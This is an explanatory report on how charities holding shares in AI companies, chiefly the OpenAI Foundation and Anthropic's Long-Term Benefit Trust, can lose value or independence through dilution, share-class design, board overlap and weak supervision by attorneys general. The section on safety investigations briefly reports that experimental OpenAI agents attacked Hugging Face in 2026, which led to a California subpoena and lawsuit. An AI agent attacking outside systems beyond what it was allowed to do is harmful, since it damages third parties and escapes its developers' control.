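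But the court values the shares at the time of the merger. If it decides the company was worth $10 billion, a charity with 10% gets $1 billion plus interest, and nothing more if a windfall arrives two years later. The charity can argue that the value should include the chance of a windfall, but the best evidence is in the company's files, which is the same problem Bridge identified with damages in England. Its main advantage over the holder of a broken promise is that it will be paid for what the company is already worth. It could also use the cash to buy shares in other AI companies.

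### Buying enough to keep up

The simplest protection is a right to buy part of each new issue. Under Delaware law, shareholders have this right only if the company's founding document or a contract grants it. English law gives it by default when a company issues shares for cash, but shareholders can vote to set it aside.

To keep its 26% stake in the March round, the Foundation would have had to buy 26% of the $122 billion issue, at a cost of $31.7 billion. As The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out, much of its wealth exists only on paper. It has since found some cash, and in the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But even $1 billion would have bought only about 3% of the shares it needed. Selling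 old OpenAI shares to buy new ones would not have raised its stake.

A shareholder with access to money can raise its stake by buying new shares. SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI in December 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), and expected a further $30 billion investment to raise this to about 13%. It planned to borrow much of the money at first. A charity could borrow against its shares, but at 8% interest, borrowing $31.7 billion would cost about $2.5 billion a year. A fall in the share price could then force the charity to sell shares at a low price.

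A right that the charity can sell is much more useful. In the example of shares sold at $40, suppose the charity has a right to buy 10% of the issue, or 2.5 million shares. Each share is worth $88 after the round, so the right is worth $48 per share, or $120 million, which equals the charity's loss from the cheap sale. If the company sells at a fair price, the right is worth nothing, but the charity doesn't lose anything either. A transferable right therefore protects the value of the stake even if the charity has no cash, but the charity's percentage still falls if it sells the right.

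### Adjusting for a lower price

Investors in start-ups often hold preferred shares that convert into more ordinary shares if the company later sells shares more cheaply. The usual method is a weighted average:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *C*)

*A* is the number of shares before the issue, *B* is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and *C* is the number the company actually issues. Suppose the charity's 10 million shares are preferred, with a conversion price of $100, and the company raises $1 billion by selling 25 million shares at $40, as before. At $100, the same money would have bought 10 million shares. The new conversion price is therefore $100 × 110/125, or $88, and each of the charity's shares converts into 100/88, or about 1.14, ordinary shares.

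A stronger version, called a full ratchet, lowers the conversion price all the way to the new price of $40. The table compares the results:

| Protection | Charity's shares after conversion | Stake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 8.0% | $880 million |
| Weighted average | 11.4 million | 9.0% | $989 million |
| Full ratchet | 25 million | 17.9% | $1,964 million |

The weighted average recovers most of the charity's loss. The full ratchet nearly doubles the value of the charity's holding at the expense of the other shareholders. That makes the ratchet hard to negotiate and could discourage investors from rescuing a company in trouble.

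Neither formula adds shares when the share price is rising, which is when a windfall is becoming more likely. OpenAI sold its March shares at a higher price than in October 2025, so neither formula would have given the Foundation any extra shares. The formulas also don't protect against a sale at a price that is low given what insiders know but still above the old price. A charity that receives its shares as a gift paid no price from which to measure a fall, so the contract would have to set one.

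### Stakes that never shrink

A non-dilutable stake solves these problems by requiring the company to give the holder enough free shares in every round to keep its percentage constant. With one, the Foundation would have kept 26% in March, and the March investors could still have received 14.3%. Everyone else's combined stake would have fallen from 74% to 59.7%, instead of to 63.4%.

Investors resist non-dilution protection because somebody has to pay for the free shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, the extra 3.7% would have been worth $31.7 billion, which is also what the Foundation would have needed to buy the shares itself. The cost equals the protected percentage multiplied by the new money raised, so a 26% non-dilutable stake works like a 26% tax on fundraising. Investors can respond by paying less per share, which moves the cost to the older holders, or by backing a rival. If the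 company then can't raise enough to buy the chips it needs, a charity's permanent 26% may be worth less than 15% of a better-funded company.

A smaller stake is easier to protect, since a non-dilutable 5% takes only $5 billion from a $100 billion round. The parties can also agree that the protection ends once the company has raised a set amount, as American universities often do when they license inventions to start-ups. That works poorly for a windfall, because an AI company may raise most of its money after any limit that early investors would accept. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is only a partial substitute, because it depends on the share price and not on the amount of dilution. The Foundation's power to appoint the board doesn't shrink when OpenAI sells ordinary shares.

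### What directors owe a diluted shareholder

Without special terms, a charity has to rely on the directors' duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Delaware judges rarely second-guess the price when independent directors sell shares to an outside investor. They look much more closely if the buyer is a director or controlling shareholder, and may require proof that both the price and the process were fair. But since 2025, a controlling shareholder can avoid this scrutiny in most deals by getting approval from either an independent committee or a majority of the votes cast by unaffiliated shareholders, though a forced buyout needs both.

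A lawsuit over a cheap share issue also may not get the charity any money. In *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021), Delaware's Supreme Court held that such a claim normally belongs to the company, not the diluted shareholder. In the example, a court might order the investor to pay the company the missing $1.5 billion. The charity's shares would then be worth $1 billion again, but it would still own 8% of the company instead of 10%.

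OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A charity could argue that a deal that reduces the public's share of AI profits neglects that purpose, though directors could reply that the money raised serves the purpose. If the company is unlisted, only shareholders who own at least 2% of it, alone or together, can sue over this balance. A charity with 2.1% would fall below that threshold after one 10% dilution and could no longer sue alone.

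## Separating votes from the right to profits

Issuing new shares reduces a charity's portion of both the votes and the profits, because an ordinary share carries both. But a company can also create different classes of shares, some with only votes and others with only a claim on profits.

The simplest method is to give one class more votes per share. Suppose a fraction *a* of a company's shares carry *k* votes each and the rest carry one. The first class then has this part of the votes:

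*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*)

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, works this way. A charity, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, owns all its A shares. These are about 24% of the company's capital but have 76% of the votes, because each carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Including its B shares, the Foundation has about 77% of the votes and 28% of the capital. The A shares keep a majority of the votes until they fall below one eleventh of the capital, so Novo Nordisk could more than double its number of shares by issuing B shares and the Foundation would still control it.

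OpenAI and Anthropic use special shares whose powers don't depend on how many other shares exist. The table shows who has power over each company and who has a claim on its profits.

| Holder | Power over the company | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77% of votes | 28% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the whole board | 26% in October 2025, probably less since |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |
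| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None | About 5% |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Class N shares, but OpenAI's give their holder control of the board, while Anthropic's have no votes.

### What Class N gives the OpenAI Foundation

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board the "sole" power to appoint directors of OpenAI's business for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that power "sole", so other shareholders may be able to remove them too, though they couldn't choose the replacements.

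The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision:

| Decision | What the Foundation can prevent |
|---|---|
| Changing the corporate governance guidelines | Directors rewriting the rules they work under |
| Changing the company's stated mission | A switch to ordinary profit-seeking |
| Selling material assets, or agreeing to a "deemed liquidation event" | A sale of the AI to someone else |
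| Issuing more Class N stock | A second holder with the same powers |
| Creating or issuing other shares that vote on electing directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock | Investors gaining control of the board |
| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that harms Class N in particular, including through a merger | Removal of the Foundation's powers by an indirect route |

Investment contracts usually treat a merger in which the existing shareholders lose control as a deemed liquidation event. They often also include an exclusive licence of the company's main technology, which can have the same effect as a sale.

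None of the Foundation's six approval rights covers dividends, borrowing or issuing shares that carry no vote on directors. The Foundation can veto a loss of control, but not a reduction in its stake or a refusal to ever pay out profits. To stop either, it would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

In safety and security decisions, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In other decisions, they have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain counts the safety and security rule as a large improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which at best would have required balancing in every decision. But Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the charter doesn't define safety and security decisions. Delaying a model that could help someone build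 a weapon clearly counts, while refusing to pay a dividend almost certainly doesn't. The rule may protect the public from a dangerous release, but it does little to get the public a share of the money.

The Foundation has one economic right that doesn't depend on dividends. The company must give it, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. Delaware's attorney general had also wanted the charity to get fair access to OpenAI's technology, according to Delaware News (2025). If advanced AI becomes much more valuable than anything else a charity can buy, this right could be worth a great deal.

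The Foundation may sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's board. Each sale to pay for grants moves it closer to having votes but no right to profits. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock, though it must notify California's attorney general before agreeing to weaken the stock's rights. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has less freedom because its articles forbid it to sell its A shares.

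### Anthropic's trust and Anthropic's founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. It can now appoint and remove four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

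The trust does this through a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, the share has no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. A single Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on those matters and also elects the other three directors. According to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds the Class F share, and any four of them can decide how it votes.

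Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share has no economic rights, but that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. The article's figures imply that the founders together own about 10% of the company. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will be entitled to about 2% of the profits but still hold 50.1% of the general votes.

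Critics have long doubted that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The listing documents have made this clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as still allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. Anthropic is giving employees other than the founders Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

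This kind of override protects the trust fairly well from outside investors, who can't use it without the founders. It offers much less protection from insiders, whom the trust most needs to be able to resist. The balance may change over time, because the Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company, while the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, but considers it a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

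Even then, the trustees' power would be indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the listing documents deny them any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can order a halt itself, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected or appoint new ones, and the model could be released before they succeeded.

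### Profits that never become dividends

The Windfall Clause report favours the opposite arrangement to Anthropic's trust. In the version that pays the public in shares, those shares carry no votes. Withholding votes fits two of the qualities that O'Keefe and colleagues look for in an organisation that distributes a windfall: AI companies should be willing to accept it, and it should be secure from improper influence. Founders and investors will usually give up money more readily than control. If a charity's shares could decide who runs the most powerful company in the world, many people would try to take over the charity.

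The drawback is that directors can keep the profits inside the company. A charity with 5% of a company that earns $1 trillion a year gets nothing if the company spends it all on data centres.

Henry Ford did something similar to the Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the Ford Motor Company. In 1916 Ford, who controlled the company, stopped paying special dividends although it had tens of millions of dollars in cash. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the industrial system. The Dodges sued, and in 1919 Michigan's Supreme Court upheld an order to pay a dividend of about $19 million, but it let Ford build a huge new factory.

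Dodge v. Ford shows that courts can help a shareholder who is denied dividends, but a charity shouldn't rely on that help. Judges rarely order dividends, and the Dodges won partly because Ford talked as if the company existed to benefit the public. A public benefit corporation does have a public purpose, so its directors could make Ford's argument with legal support, especially if they said that more computing power would make AI safer.

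Anthropic's investors shouldn't expect dividends soon, and a section of Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing is titled "There Will Be No Dividends". If the founders keep only 2% of the company, they will have little personal reason to start paying dividends, since they would receive $20 million of every $1 billion paid out. Investors who want cash can sell their shares on the stock market instead. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares have the same economic rights as the public's, and Anthropic's Class N shares generally gain a vote when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but each sale gives up part of a later windfall.

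A better remedy is to let non-voting shares gain votes when the company doesn't pay. The New York Stock Exchange expects listed preferred shares to give their holders the right to elect at least two directors after six missed quarterly dividends. An AI company could give a charity non-voting shares that gain the right to elect two directors if the company's profits exceed 1% of world output and it pays out less than, for example, a fifth of them. Founders would keep full control until a windfall arrived, and could keep it afterwards by paying out the required share. Two directors out of seven couldn't force a dividend, but they would see the accounts, which would make a lawsuit much easier.

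### Control without a stake

A body that has votes but no financial stake can ignore the share price. Suppose that delaying a dangerous model would reduce OpenAI's value by 10%. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a Foundation with 22% would lose about $27 billion, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing if they faced the same decision. This is the main argument for keeping the trustees free of any financial interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents that separation as deliberate.

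But the trustees also gain nothing by acting, and their share doesn't provide the money they need for lawyers and technical experts. OpenAI's charity had both problems in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the charity had little cash and only a distant claim on profits. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

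The Novo Nordisk Foundation had much more success two years later. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half since 2024. The Foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board proposed. In October 2025 the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave. The next month, shareholders elected new directors, with Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. He also chaired the Foundation and had once been the company's chief executive. The Foundation held 77% of the votes, so it didn't need any other shareholder's support.

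The comparison is weak evidence that votes work better when their holder also has a lot of money at stake. OpenAI's staff could have taken much of the company's value to a competitor, while Novo Nordisk's patents and factories would have stayed with the company even if its staff had objected. The Foundation also acted to fix a commercial problem, so its success doesn't show that a charity with a large stake would act as firmly when its mission conflicted with profit.

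The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's is a closer parallel to Anthropic's trust. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that uses the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that such guardians achieve the opposite of what they intend. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever, which controlled the finances, sold the Israeli business to a local licensee over the independent directors' objections, and the sales continued.

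Votes alone are also a weak way to share profits. Anthropic's trust has no claim on a windfall, so it can't collect one for the public. It can at most elect directors who choose to give money away, for example by adding shares to the Public Benefit Fund.

### Sales, listings and government orders

A stock market listing changes the least. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the trust with its four directors and the founders with their 50.1%, and issuing more ordinary shares can't change either. OpenAI's Class N should also survive a listing. Investors often dislike such arrangements but buy the shares anyway. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. A listing also makes it easier for a charity to sell a few shares whenever it needs cash.

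The sale of a whole company usually preserves the value of a right to profits but ends the right to vote. A buyer who pays cash for all of OpenAI would owe the Foundation its part of the price, but would be unlikely to want a charity to keep choosing the directors. Because the Foundation can refuse to approve the sale, it can demand a higher price or a continuing role. Anthropic's trust has similar leverage through the directors it elects, since a Delaware merger normally needs the board's approval as well as the shareholders'. But if the trust let a sale go ahead, it would receive nothing for its share and have no money to pursue its purpose elsewhere.

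A government can also take away a shareholder's votes without taking its right to profits. In October 2025 a Dutch court suspended the chief executive of Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under the management of an independent administrator. The Chinese company Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer vote them. The Dutch government had intervened a few days earlier because it feared that vital technology would leave Europe. A government that wanted control of an AI company could take the votes attached to a charity's special shares in the same way, and might prefer this to buying the whole company.

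A government could sometimes direct an AI company without taking any shares. If a valid law required OpenAI to supply a model to the army, the directors would have to obey, regardless of who appointed them or what the charter required them to consider. The OpenAI Foundation would still own its part of any profits from the contract. If the government instead took the shares and paid their market value, the foundation could receive hundreds of billions of dollars for its ordinary shares, while Anthropic's trust might receive almost nothing for the power to choose most of a board.

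## Insider capture of charities and the attorneys general who supervise them

The OpenAI Foundation's special shares let it choose the company's directors and block a sale, but those powers matter little if the Foundation's board doesn't want to use them. Nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that September.

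### How a charity comes to serve its company

Nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to judge their own work when the Foundation considers holding back a product or replacing a company director. Six votes make a majority, so the nine can decide every question without the other two directors. If all nine recused themselves because of the conflict, two people would be left in charge of about $167 billion. Directors who often oppose the company's management also risk losing a seat that brings prestige, useful contacts and, at many companies, generous pay.

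Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint the company's board is "effectively meaningless". The power would then mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Even a determined Foundation would face some resistance, because shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote. However, shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

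The Foundation also depends on the company for information and staff. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors, but his committee consists of part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the Foundation's senior staff, is an OpenAI co-founder who moved there from the company (Fortune, 2026). The company's deputy general counsel signed the 2025 agreement with California on the Foundation's behalf. Under that agreement, the company's chief compliance officer helps train the shared directors to keep their two duties separate.

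Outside investments create a further conflict. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all personally owned shares in Cerebras. Their shareholdings don't show that OpenAI paid too much, but if a company overpays a supplier by $1 billion, a charity that owns 22% of the company bears about $220 million of the loss, while directors who own part of the supplier may gain.

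Shared directors can help a charity supervise its company, because they know far more about the business than outsiders would. The same man has chaired both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and its drug company since November 2025, although critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy describe the foundation's board as fully independent and contrast it with OpenAI's. Some overlap is probably unavoidable when a charity controls a company, but nine of 11 directors, as at OpenAI, is a lot.

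Capture could also make the Foundation reluctant to sell its shares. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI shares collapse. Diversifying could also improve its chance of sharing in a windfall, since a charity with shares in several AI companies is more likely to own part of the most successful one. An independent charity might sell some OpenAI shares and buy Anthropic's. But a large sale could lower the price at which OpenAI sells new shares, and people who run OpenAI would find it awkward to invest in a rival.

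Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defends the Foundation's close connection to the company. He argues that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can spend on charitable work. That is true, but the stake also gives the Foundation a reason not to interfere with a profitable product.

### The grant record

OpenAI's charity spent $51 million in 2018 but only $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. It granted about $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that nearly all of the 2025 money went to 208 American nonprofits for work such as AI literacy and job training.

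In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). By December it had approved that much but paid out only part of it. The approvals equal about 0.6% of the assets it held at the end of 2025. At $1 billion a year, its $25 billion programme for health and AI resilience would take 25 years.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to spend about 5% of its assets each year, as American private foundations generally do. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% would be more than $8 billion. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources.

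Slow spending is weak evidence of capture. A charity that wants a large part of a windfall has good reason to keep its shares, and one that tried to hand out $8 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it. The choice of grants may be better evidence. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation could favour training people to use ChatGPT over research that finds dangers in OpenAI's models.

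OpenAI gave $450,000 to PICO California, a member of the critical coalition EyesOnOpenAI, with no special limits on its advocacy. PICO planned to stay in the coalition. But OpenAI also subpoenaed the internal communications of several nonprofit critics, including coalition members, to look for ties to Elon Musk, who was suing it. The critics saw this as intimidation.

### Who can sue

If a company's directors betray its shareholders, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and courts generally don't let people sue it just because they might benefit from its work, since almost anyone could then sue. A charity's directors can often sue one another, but most of the Foundation's directors have the same conflict.

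Enforcement therefore falls mainly to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California and Delaware, and governors, legislators or judges choose the others. Attorneys general also handle consumer fraud, pollution and much else, and many have only a few lawyers to supervise every charity in the state.

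### What California and Delaware can do

California's agreement with OpenAI gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, more to work with than charity law alone. The main supervisory terms are:

| Term | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Separate directors | The safety committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other Foundation director serve only on the Foundation's board |
| Meetings | Members of a Foundation board committee are available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter |
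| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California |
| Experts | The Foundation pays for experts whom the attorney general hires to review those changes |
| Court | Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco |

If the Foundation's board wants to let another company buy OpenAI, it must first send the attorney general all the material facts. The 21-day period doesn't start until that notice is complete. The attorney general can then hire bankers and lawyers at the Foundation's expense. If he thinks the directors are betraying the mission, he can ask a court to stop the deal before it closes. John Bridge's proposal for a day's notice in a windfall contract had the same purpose.

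The attorney general cannot veto the deal, however, and has to persuade a judge to block it. Twenty-one days is little time to build a case. Delaware took more than a year to review the 2025 restructuring, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis.

The notice term also doesn't cover several ways the public could lose money. OpenAI doesn't have to notify California before issuing shares that dilute the Foundation, and the Foundation doesn't have to give notice before selling ordinary shares or giving up its warrant. The agreement sets no minimum for the Foundation's grants or the company's dividends. Bonta kept all his other legal powers, so he could still sue on the grounds that such decisions breached the directors' duties, but he might learn of them too late.

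Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second separate director a few weeks before the deadline. It also partly met Not For Private Gain's request for a new director with relevant expertise. But he and Kolter are experts in AI and its safety, and neither appointment ensures that the Foundation has an independent majority to argue for the public's share of the money.

California has insisted on more separation between charity and company before. When nonprofit health insurers there became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their accumulated wealth went to new foundations, including the California Endowment, with boards separate from the companies. Such a foundation is much harder for the company to capture, but it also has no say over the company's products. OpenAI's critics wanted its charity to keep that say.

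Delaware's terms are almost the same as California's. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made them conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain matches Delaware's paragraphs with California's on separate directors, meetings, notice, experts and training. The promise to keep both headquarters in California appears to have no Delaware counterpart.

The two states differ more in how they checked the deal. Moelis advised Delaware, while California's agreement states that Bonta relied solely on what OpenAI had told him and his advisers. Having two supervisors gives the public some protection if one is busy or unwilling to act. But a later California attorney general could agree with the Foundation to end that state's agreement, or could choose not to enforce it.

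### Investigations about safety, not charity

Bracy and Orson Aguilar wrote in July 2026 that California's attorney general had confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI, in response to a public records request, that the state was still investigating OpenAI. That month, experimental AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack, and he had served a subpoena by the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

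He sued on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants and alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the Foundation's duties as a charity. Such a case is probably easier to win, because the state doesn't have to prove that directors put the company ahead of the mission. But the state is also asking for civil penalties, and any that the Foundation had to pay would come from assets meant for the public.

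The complaint also casts doubt on how much the attorney general learns from the regular meetings. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to give his office timely information about its operations, but he alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, a charity's supervisor can struggle to learn what an AI company is doing even when he can legally demand documents.

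Other states have also focused on consumers. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Attorneys general are willing to confront the company, but there is much less sign that they would go to court over the Foundation's share of its profits.

EyesOnOpenAI has therefore turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American stock markets. It asked the SEC to delay OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company discloses the risks in its governance. The SEC could reveal facts that the charity's supervisors haven't published. However, its job is to protect investors, some of whom would gain if the Foundation became weaker.

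### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, tried to enforce its charitable duties himself. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit. Donors usually lose control of a gift once they have made it, so Musk needed to show that his donations had created a charitable trust, in which the recipient must use the money for an agreed purpose.

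In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would be inclined to block the restructuring if such a trust existed, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, she sent the claim to trial and rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had no right to sue because he had donated through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

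Musk also tried to sue on the public's behalf. California's attorney general can authorise a private person, called a relator, to bring a case for the state. The office refused in April 2025, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). The office noted that relators generally have no personal stake in the outcome, while Musk, who had bid for the charitable assets earlier that year, appeared to want them for himself.

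The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and it never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The ruling leaves open whether a donor can hold a charity to its original purpose, but it shows how badly a time limit can fit a promise about the distant future. Musk had three years to sue and filed in August 2024, so the jury must have thought he knew, or should have known, enough by August 2021, when the charity still had its claim to profits above the caps. A donor who sues at the first sign of trouble may have little evidence, but waiting until the windfall arrives may mean suing decades too late.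 California's attorney general has ten years to bring such cases, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Private enforcement also requires someone with a great deal of money and a reason to spend it. Musk had both, but he also ran a competing AI company, which made his motives easy to question. A donor with nothing to gain would represent the public better but would be less likely to pay for years of litigation. Musk's case did produce evidence that the attorneys general hadn't published, including details of Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI.

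### The Hershey Trust and local politics

An attorney general who does step in may not be acting for the charity's beneficiaries. Milton Hershey, founder of the American chocolate company, gave most of his shares in it to a trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children. By 2002, the trust held about 77% of the company's votes, and Hershey shares made up more than half of the trust's assets. Pennsylvania's attorney general's office had encouraged the trustees to diversify.

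In July 2002 news broke that the trustees planned to sell the company, and its share price jumped from about $62 to $78. Workers and residents of the town of Hershey feared that a buyer would close factories. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale because it would harm the community. A judge temporarily blocked it in early September. Two weeks later, the trustees voted 10–7 to turn down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

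The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that abandoning the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. Hershey's shares have risen a great deal since then, so keeping them may not have hurt the school in the long run. But Fisher opposed the sale to protect local jobs, not because he expected the shares to rise. Those jobs mattered to many voters but were not the purpose of the trust. Fisher still lost the election, and Pennsylvania then changed its law to require trustees in similar cases to consider the effect on the community.

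California has comparable interests in OpenAI. The state's agreement with the company notes that it provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. Bonta's announcement of the agreement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. The directors can still move the headquarters if their duties require it.

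If the Foundation wanted to accept a very good offer from a buyer who would move OpenAI to Texas, California's attorney general would have 21 days' notice, experts paid for by the charity and a strong political reason to object. If another buyer offered much less but promised to keep the jobs in San Francisco, he might be tempted to let that sale go ahead. Blocking the first sale or allowing the second would lose money for the Foundation's beneficiaries, hardly any of whom vote in California.

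## Irrevocable gifts, purpose trusts and escrow

A founder who doesn't trust a charity's future directors to keep its shares can put the shares in a trust and forbid the trustee to sell them. She also has to give up her own power to cancel the trust, because an investor or a government could otherwise press her to use it.

### Giving shares away for good

Suppose a founder wants to give away 50 million shares in her AI company, worth $100 each. She starts by signing a trust deed, which sets out the trust's purpose, the trustee's powers and who gets the property if the trust ends. The deed should state that the trust is irrevocable, because otherwise, in California and many other states, she could normally revoke it.

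Next, she has the company record the trustee as the new holder in its stock ledger. Until then she has only promised a gift, and courts enforce promised gifts much less readily than completed ones. Afterwards the trustee is the legal owner and must vote the shares and spend the dividends as the deed requires.

Somebody also has to be able to sue a trustee who breaks the rules. If the trust is for the founder's children, they can sue, and if it is a charity, the state attorney general can. But a purpose trust, which holds property for a stated purpose instead of for named people, may have no one who can sue. For that reason, judges in England and America long refused to uphold most purpose trusts that weren't charitable. Many American states now allow them, and the founder can name an enforcer in the deed, or a court can appoint one, to sue the trustee if necessary.

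The best enforcer is probably a charity that receives the dividends, because it loses money whenever the trustee neglects the job. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggest that when a charity distributes a windfall, its charter should give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor and sue the charity's managers, following the law scholar Geoffrey Manne.

Charitable trusts can last forever. Many states follow a model law that makes non-charitable purpose trusts unenforceable after 21 years, so one created in 2026 could lapse in 2047, before a late windfall arrives. Delaware sets no such limit on trusts that hold shares.

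Under the same model law, if a court decides that a trust owns more than its purpose requires, the surplus goes back to the giver or her heirs unless the deed provides otherwise. A windfall could trigger this rule, since a trust that pays for AI safety inspections might have a use for $5 billion but not for $500 billion. The founder should therefore name a charity in the deed to receive any surplus.

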